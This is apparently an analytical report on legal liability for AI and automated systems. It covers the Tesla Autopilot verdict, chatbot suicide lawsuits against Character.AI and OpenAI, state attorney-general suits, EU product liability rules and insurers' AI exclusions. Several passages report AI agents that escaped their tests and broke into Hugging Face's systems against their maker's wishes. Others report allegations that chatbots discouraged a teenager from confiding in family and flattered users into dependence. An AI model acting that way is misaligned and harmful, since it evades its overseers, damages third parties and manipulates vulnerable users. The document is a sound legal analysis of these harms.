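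Drivers' overconfidence was foreseeable. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that the car could drive itself. A 2016 Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but the consumer-expectation test concerns what ordinary consumers believe.

On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Judge Beth Bloom instead asked whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and found that reasonable people could disagree. McGee had never read the owner's manual. Under Florida law, this usually defeats a claim about the manual's warnings, unless the maker's fault prevented the user from reading them. The claimants said the manual, which was available only on the car's touchscreen, was hard to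 find.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* says the case raises the old question of how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. The article suggests that a jury may be more willing to blame the designers when a company markets its system as a step towards autonomy.

### The disputed vehicle data

The claimants accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from McGee's car. According to Tesla's motion, the judge found before the trial that Tesla had not acted in bad faith and that the delay in getting the data had not harmed the claimants. Their experts eventually got the data and relied on it heavily. After hearing the evidence, she ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. But she let the claimants'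 lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

Tesla called this the most serious error of the trial. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, had told the press that the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025, two months after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. This makes it harder for Tesla to present the accusation as baseless. Its narrower legal point still holds, because what a company does with data after a crash is weak evidence of whether the car's design was defective beforehand.

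### How the jury reached $243 million

The verdict of 1 August 2025 covered two cases that the court had joined, Benavides v. Tesla and Angulo v. Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and gave Tesla 33% of the blame. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation, but all of the $200 million in punitive damages:

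0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Tesla was a cause. A claimant has to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, but an injury can have several such factors. The jury divided the blame only after finding that Tesla's product was one of them.

Before the trial Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, a quarter of the eventual award, according to Electrek (2026).

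### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion, it also objected to evidence about other accidents and about statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, many of which concerned future cars. It warned that such verdicts would make manufacturers abandon safety features because they feared how reckless drivers might use them.

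The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, calls this effect an "innovation tax". One of the three represents insurers, who pay many awards of this kind. The brief also points out that extra safety features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

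The warning about innovation has some merit, because a driver-assistance system can save many lives and still contribute to a few deaths. But Tesla could have kept Autopilot and added two of the missing features, which would have restricted the system or checked on its driver. A maker that pays for crashes like this one also has a reason to develop better safeguards.

The punitive damages are probably more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability, because appeal courts usually defer to juries on disputed facts but decide questions of law for themselves. According to Tesla, Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for a reckless disregard of human life equivalent to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash, on a record Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also complains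 that the award is nearly 10,000 times the comparable civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle.

The appeal court could order a new trial or choose among several amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Possible outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share of the compensation | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
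| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages, and total losses reduced to $69 million, as Tesla asks | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row depends on how the court reads Florida's cap. Tesla reads it as three times the compensation left after the deduction for McGee's fault. If the cap were three times the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not affect the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's reading but would prefer the court to reverse the verdict altogether.

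A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Autopilot is part of a car, which is plainly a product. Chatbot companies have argued that theirs is a service, or speech.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, the company's app for conversations with invented characters. She alleged that the app's design was unsafe for children and contributed to his death.

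On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Orlando let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US constitution that protects free expression.

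The ruling was important for claimants but limited. At this stage of a case, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In the European Union, new rules explicitly count software as a product.

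Another possible defence is Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own software writes the answers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. It counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI in June 2026.

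### Raine v. OpenAI and other private suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had been talking with GPT-4o for months. His parents allege that the model gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Adam died two weeks before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so the case concerns earlier versions of the model.

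OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, it blamed misuse of ChatGPT and pointed to its terms of use, which bar users under 18 without a parent's consent and prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents families, announced further negligence suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of the group's earlier cases against OpenAI now form a single coordinated proceeding in California, which should keep judges from deciding the same preliminary questions differently.

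Google faces similar claims. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that parents in North Carolina sued the company after their 13-year-old daughter had discussed suicide with its AI tools for months on a school laptop. They allege that Google added Gemini to school products without giving parents and administrators fair warning. A warning to the child would not be enough in such a case, because the adults who could have stepped in would not see it.

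The argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm is most prominent in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

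This defence is stronger than in a case about careless driving, because American courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, and millions of people ask chatbots about weapons for innocent reasons. But a chatbot company can examine what a user has written, which the maker of an ordinary product cannot do. If the conversations contained clear signs of a plan, the question would be whether a reasonable company would have noticed them and acted.

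### The suits by eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had been the first state to do so, on 1 June. It also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. They describe conversations that allegedly encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also present sycophancy as a way of making users dependent, and accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Several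 complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

All of these claims are still allegations. The states have one advantage over the families, because a government that sues over misleading safety claims can usually win without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. It has to show what the company told the public and that this was likely to mislead people. Any penalties would normally go to the state, so these suits may change OpenAI's behaviour without compensating the victims.

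### How the chatbot cases differ from the Autopilot case

McGee's carelessness reduced what Tesla owed the people his car hit, who were not at fault themselves. In most of the chatbot suits, the user is also the victim, so a jury could reduce the award because of the user's own conduct. In some states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. But juries may be unwilling to assign much blame to a child or someone who was seriously ill. OpenAI's terms of use are also a weak defence if the company knew that many teenagers ignored them, just as the warnings in Tesla's manual did not settle whether Tesla should have restricted Autopilot.

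The claimants say both companies undermined their own warnings. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive but called the system Autopilot. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". A chatbot can also weaken a warning within a single conversation, for example by recommending a helpline and then continuing to discuss the user's plan. How often ChatGPT recommended help is therefore less informative than what it wrote afterwards.

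In both kinds of case, the company's records may show that it had noticed a particular user's problem. The 23 strikeouts were evidence that Tesla could tell McGee was misusing Autopilot. The 377 flagged messages would be similar evidence against OpenAI, if the Raines are right about them. The defence can use records too, as OpenAI has done with the same conversations. A full transcript is better evidence than a car's log because it contains both sides of the exchange. But a conversation is harder to reproduce than a crash test with the same model of car, because a chatbot may answer differently each time and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Claimants will therefore need the company to preserve the old version of the chatbot as well as the conversations.

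Cause is probably the hardest thing to prove about a chatbot. According to the order in the Autopilot case, a claimant loses if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 10,000 vulnerable people come to serious harm each month without a chatbot and 3 in 10,000 with one. The share of the harm among users that is due to the chatbot is

(3 − 2) / 3 = 33%

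This would be a serious danger to the public, but the chatbot would probably not be the cause in any one user's case. A claimant relying on statistics alone could win only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. A transcript can change the odds in an individual case, for instance if a user wrote that they wanted to tell their parents and the chatbot talked them out of it.

The speech defence has no real equivalent in the Autopilot case. Courts have generally refused to hold publishers liable when a book or song allegedly drove somebody to suicide, and chatbot companies want the same protection. The Garcia ruling suggests that claimants can respond by complaining about missing age checks or parental alerts instead of the chatbot's words. The distinction between design and speech is less clear in practice, because a filter that ends conversations about suicide is part of the app's design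 but is meant to control what the chatbot writes.

### A Senate proposal on break-ins by AI agents

Existing law serves the victims of a computer break-in less well. Hugging Face could make a good argument that OpenAI was careless in July 2026, since monitoring the tests would probably have been cheap and the agents' escape in May had made this kind of harm foreseeable. But American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, such as staff time spent on an investigation. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intent, which is hard to show when a company's agents acted against its wishes.

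In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed holding the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The argument is sound for providers' civil liability. The provider decides how to isolate and monitor its tests, while the victim usually does not know about them. If the provider has to pay for the damage, it must take the cost of a break-in into account when it decides on precautions, as in the Hand formula.

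Extending liability to users is harder to justify. A small firm that rents an agent to tidy its files can do little to foresee or prevent a break-in, though it should answer for plainly risky instructions. Criminal liability is a further problem because serious crimes normally require intent or at least recklessness. The threat of prosecuting engineers for an agent's unforeseen acts would also discourage companies from looking for such acts more than a duty to report them does.

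Congress could avoid most of this by making providers pay for damage their agents cause during tests and reserving criminal penalties for people who knowingly let an agent continue after it has broken into someone else's system.

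## The European Union's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, national laws in the European Union should let people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules come from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. In the American lawsuits, chatbot companies can argue that they offer a service or speech rather than a product. The new directive defines software as a product, so European disputes will mostly be about whether the software was defective and whether it caused the harm.

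### Where and when the rules apply

Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026) and Croatia (July 2026) had done so. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were on course to pass theirs in the autumn. Seven countries, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

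In a country that misses the deadline, victims will mostly have to rely on the old national law, because a directive alone does not let one private party sue another. Courts there should still interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union corrected the mistake in May 2026. An app released in 2025 stays under the old rules, which do not mention software, unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

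### Who is liable for which software

The directive places liability mainly on the manufacturer, which for an AI system is the provider. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's phone or the provider's servers. A company that puts its own brand on somebody else's system also counts as a manufacturer, so a deployer that sells a renamed chatbot can be liable too. If a faulty model makes a larger product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the model's maker or the product's maker. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many large AI providers are, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

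The rules exempt free and open-source software if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Information is not a product under the directive, so the rules do not cover a bad medical tip in an e-book. A chatbot company might argue that its answers are also just information. That argument looks weak, because the answers come from running the software, and the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mention damage that software causes "through its execution". Still, this will probably be one of the first points courts have to settle.

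### When unpredictable behaviour is a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what the individual user hoped for. Article 7 lists factors they must take into account, including any ability of the product to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product to be able to develop "unexpected behaviour" is responsible for any resulting harm.

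Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as that resulting from a lapse of concentration or children's behaviour. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so terms of use that ban children would be a weak defence for a chatbot provider.

Providers are strictly liable only for harm caused by a defect, not for every mistake. A sepsis alert that misses one case in five may be as safe as patients are entitled to expect, in which case a patient whose illness it missed has no claim. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will probably look at similar products, what doctors achieve without the alert, and what the provider promised. They also have to consider the alert's failure to prevent harm, because that is its purpose. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective.

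In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) criticises the directive for keeping this test. He argues that many accidents involving autonomous systems will result from poor performance rather than a lack of safety in the legal sense. The distinction may matter less for a medical app, where a wrong answer is itself dangerous, than for a household robot that works badly and breaks a vase.

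### Updates and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence for software, updates and connected digital services within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. If an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 caused a user a medically recognised psychological injury, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the model had been safe when it was launched a year earlier.

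The manufacturer is also liable if someone is harmed because it failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, although the directive does not oblige anyone to release updates. A company that stops supporting a product may still be able to update it, so announcing the end of support probably does not end its liability. If the owner fails to install an available update, however, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing.

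It is less clear whether a company is liable for drift, for example when a medical model becomes inaccurate because nobody retrains it for new patients. The recital on missing updates mainly covers security flaws, but Article 11 refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which seems broad enough to include retraining.

### Modifications by other companies

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. It has the same defences as other manufacturers and can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. Product safety laws may define which modifications are substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's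 risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning a general chatbot to recommend drug doses would probably meet this definition, but changing its tone would not. The original provider may also remain liable if it authorised the change, because the directive treats authorised modifications as within its control. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service therefore has a reason to check what its customers use it for.

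### The time limits

A victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and the identity of a liable company. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market. This limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, such as a cancer that develops long after faulty software delivered too much radiation.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. Suppose an app reaches the market in January 2027, an update in November 2036 introduces a fault, and the fault injures somebody in February 2037. If the update was minor, the victim's right to compensation expired a month before the injury, but if it was substantial, the right lasts until November 2046. The victim and the company will therefore dispute whether the update was substantial.

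### "We could not predict this output"

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew.

A provider that could not predict a particular output would not meet this standard on that ground alone. It has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is usually a general tendency of the system and not one sentence or one dose. The different meanings of "unpredictable" have different consequences here:

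- If the provider knew that its model sometimes gave dangerous doses but not which user would receive one, the defect was already known.
- If the provider did not know how often this happened, the defence should still fail when published methods could have revealed the problem. Angell and colleagues, for instance, found harmful replies by drawing thousands of answers to each request.
- If nobody anywhere had thought of this kind of failure, and no available test would have shown it, the defence might succeed.

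Even in the last case, the defence may be available only briefly. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A company could argue that this lets it choose the earlier date. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the company must keep up with new discoveries for as long as it can update the product. On that reading, the defence would end once researchers or users had made the failure known.

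Very rare failures are harder to judge. A provider might argue that no realistic test could find a fault that occurs once in a billion uses. But if people use the product a billion times a month, complaints may reveal the fault soon after release. Courts will have to decide how much searching the phrase "could be discovered" requires.

Member states may keep existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if a public interest justifies them and they are proportionate, but they normally have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025), which runs to August 2026, nine countries have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft law continues to exclude it.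 Hungary restricts the defence for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products. A country could presumably also restrict it for medical AI.

### Getting the evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. For an AI system, most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who can see a document. The court can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The company can also request evidence from the claimant.

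According to the recitals, disclosure can also include new documents that the company creates by compiling or sorting what it already has. Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order this. Finland's draft does not require new material and rules out fines for a company that refuses to comply.

Bertolini doubts that disclosure will help much. Victims may need inside information to make their claim plausible enough to get disclosure, and a company can then hand over more documents than they can review. Users of a chatbot or an app probably need less inside information, because they often have their own record of its output.

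If the evidence is still insufficient, Article 10 lets the court presume some facts, unless the company disproves them:

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the required evidence | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the harm | The product is defective |
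| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second row covers systems that lack the logging the law requires, so a company cannot benefit from failing to keep records. The last row matters most for AI because the recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works.

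Courts in many European countries require proof to a high degree of probability. Suppose a court must normally be 90% sure, and the evidence makes a defect 60% likely. The claimant would lose under the usual standard but win with the presumption, unless the company produced better evidence. The directive does not give a percentage for "likely", so countries may interpret it differently. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

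### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose computers a faulty AI agent has damaged cannot use these rules. The directive also limits the kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, including lost income |
| Pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| Damage to a laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
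| Damage to a machine used only for business | No |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless the owner can recover them free of charge |
| Deleted work files, even from a private laptop | No |
| Damage to the defective product itself | No |
| Money lost through an AI agent's bad purchase | No |
| A job refused because of a discriminatory hiring tool | No |

The directive excludes many of the harms that people associate with AI. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses them money. Agents increasingly handle money, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan, which leaves an agent's losses to the customer.

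People whose losses the directive excludes may still have a claim under contract law, anti-discrimination law or a country's general rules on negligence. But they cannot use the directive's presumptions to support that claim and may have to prove that the company was at fault.

For the losses it covers, the directive bars companies from limiting their liability in their terms and countries from capping it. A third party's fault does not reduce what the victim receives. In the Autopilot case, the driver's share of the blame cut the compensation Tesla owed by two thirds. Under the directive, the people hit by the car could claim all their covered losses from the manufacturer if the car was defective, although the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

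### A health app that fails after an update

Suppose a company launches an app in Croatia in March 2027. The app estimates the carbohydrates in a photographed meal and recommends an insulin dose to people with diabetes. In April 2030, the company replaces the image model in a routine update. A month later, the app tells a user to take 12 units of insulin for a meal that would normally need four. Her blood sugar drops so far that she faints, breaking her wrist and destroying her phone, which was worth €700. Treatment costs her €3,000, and she loses €5,000 in wages.

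She has until May 2033 to sue, assuming she knows right away that the app was at fault and who made it. The final cut-off is in March 2037. Her screenshots and hospital records make the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its tests, complaints and dose records. The company hands over 50,000 pages, and the court asks for an understandable summary.

The summary shows that before the update, ten in every million recommendations were at least double the correct dose. Afterwards, the figure was 150. The share of these errors that resulted from the update is therefore

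(150 − 10) / 150 = 93%

The court may regard a tripled dose as an obvious malfunction. If it does not, but accepts that a patient would find it excessively difficult to explain an image model's error and that a defect is likely, it presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the harm, because dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose.

The company has several possible replies:

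- It argues that the app was safe in 2027. This fails because the company controlled the update.
- It points to a notice telling users to check every dose. This does not make the app safe, but if she ignored a clear alert about this particular dose, the court might reduce her compensation.
- It argues that nobody could have predicted the error. Croatia has kept the state-of-knowledge defence, but the company's own records revealed the higher error rate, and a test on a large set of meal photographs would probably have done so before the release.
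- It asks for the data from her glucose monitor. If they show that her blood sugar was already falling sharply before she took the insulin, the company could rebut the presumption about the cause.

If the glucose data support her account, she should win €8,700 plus any compensation for pain and suffering that Croatian law allows. If the court found her 20% to blame, the €8,700 would fall to €6,960. She could not recover the price of the app. If Finland's draft becomes law, the company could not use the argument about scientific knowledge there.

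She might never sue, because expert evidence could cost more than her claim is worth. But consumer organisations may be able to bring one action for many users, and the directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts. A single case could therefore help others who received wrong doses.

### Objections from companies and replies from consumers

Lawyers who advise companies expect the directive to lead to more claims. Covington says published judgments may prompt follow-on litigation. Reed Smith warns that companies could have to disclose advice from their in-house lawyers, which many EU countries do not protect as confidential. Internal incident reports could also become evidence, which gives companies another reason to write little down. But a company with few records will find it harder to rebut a presumption.

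*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, criticised demands for more AI regulation at a time when European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Kokalari was speaking about additional rules, but companies can make the same complaint about strict liability, since a small firm may delay a useful product if it cannot estimate what the product's failures will cost. The directive offers such firms limited help. A company that uses a small software maker's component can agree not to reclaim compensation from that maker, but victims can still sue either of them.

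*Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, by the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists the revised directive among the organisation's successes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, responds to the argument about innovation by comparing AI to an exploding phone charger. She says nobody would call the charger innovative, and its manufacturer would have to pay.

There is also an economic reply, which is that the company can spread the losses across its users. If an app with two million users injures 30 of them and each loses €10,000, the total is €300,000, or 15 cents per user. The company can add that to the price, while an injured user without a claim bears the whole €10,000. Pricing in the losses works less well when nobody can estimate the number of injuries in advance, which is often the case for AI.

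Experience with the 1985 directive suggests that both sides may overestimate what will change. Bertolini found that few victims had sued under it and even fewer had won. He also found no evidence that it had made companies invest more in safety, whereas safety regulation and concern for their reputation had. The new presumptions may bring more victims to court, but claims over small injuries will remain expensive to pursue.

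### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission originally planned to cover some of the gaps with a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed on 28 September 2022 together with the new product rules. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal's history, *AI liability directive*, the directive would have let courts presume a causal link when an AI system caused harm and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

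The proposal would have helped people who sued under national fault-based liability laws, which in some countries cover losses that the product rules exclude. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* gives discrimination as an example. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could have asked for the records behind the decision. But the applicant would still have had to show fault, because the proposal did not introduce strict liability.

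The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. National governments were reluctant, and the Parliament was divided. Its consumer protection committee called the law "premature and unnecessary" in May 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The withdrawal became official in October 2025. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025).

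Bertolini thought that adopting the proposal unchanged would have been even worse than dropping it. In his view, claimants would have had to prove a great deal to benefit from its presumptions, and the law would have fitted badly with 27 national systems. He prefers strict liability for high-risk AI, with one clearly identified operator that pays the victim first and can then recover money from other companies. This would make claims much simpler, but it would depend on the list of high-risk systems, which leaves out ordinary chatbots.

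The debate resumed in October 2026 after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objects that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

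Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for this. The new product rules would not have covered it, because the victim was a company and the model behind most of the attack had never been on the market.

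## Insurers that exclude AI from their policies

When a business has to compensate someone, its insurer usually pays. In the United States, the standard cover is commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which pays, for instance, when a customer slips on a shop's wet floor. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from these policies by attaching a short form.

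The forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts the wording most CGL insurers base their policies on. The forms are optional, and at least one insurer has written its own, much broader exclusion.

### What businesses had before

Older policies mostly did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that under a commercial general liability (CGL) policy without an AI exclusion, AI is like any other cause of injury. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a dish contained no nuts, the policy should pay for the allergic reaction, as it would if a waiter had made the mistake. The law firm Fenwick says cyber policies could similarly cover a data leak through an AI system.

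Nobody knows what silent cover includes until an insurer contests a claim. For example, some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, they may not cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, gives this example and cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. The estimate comes from a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist AI policies and so benefits if businesses distrust their old ones.

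### What the exclusions remove

ISO wrote three versions for CGL insurance:

| Form | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and invasion of privacy, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

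The definition in the second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". ChatGPT clearly fits this definition, but a sepsis model that produces a score probably doesn't. An insurer could still argue that a score is a response. American courts usually interpret an ambiguous exclusion in the customer's favour, but there is no leading case on these forms yet.

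The words "arising out of" may matter more. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a lawsuit against it mentions AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion extends to failing to recognise AI-generated content made by someone else. A company that paid a fraudster after a convincing fake video call might therefore have no cover for the resulting claims.

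### How many insurers use them

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filings by insurers for generative AI exclusions as of 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none a year earlier. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is an overstatement, because the count is of filings, not policies. A national insurer can file the same form in dozens of states without attaching it to any customer's policy.

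*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", notes that insurers often file a form to keep the option of using it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

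Regulators have put up little resistance to these exclusions. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Big "I" reports an approval rate of just over 41% for the first months of the year and a rejection rate below 1%. The two approval figures may be compatible if most of the other filings were still pending.

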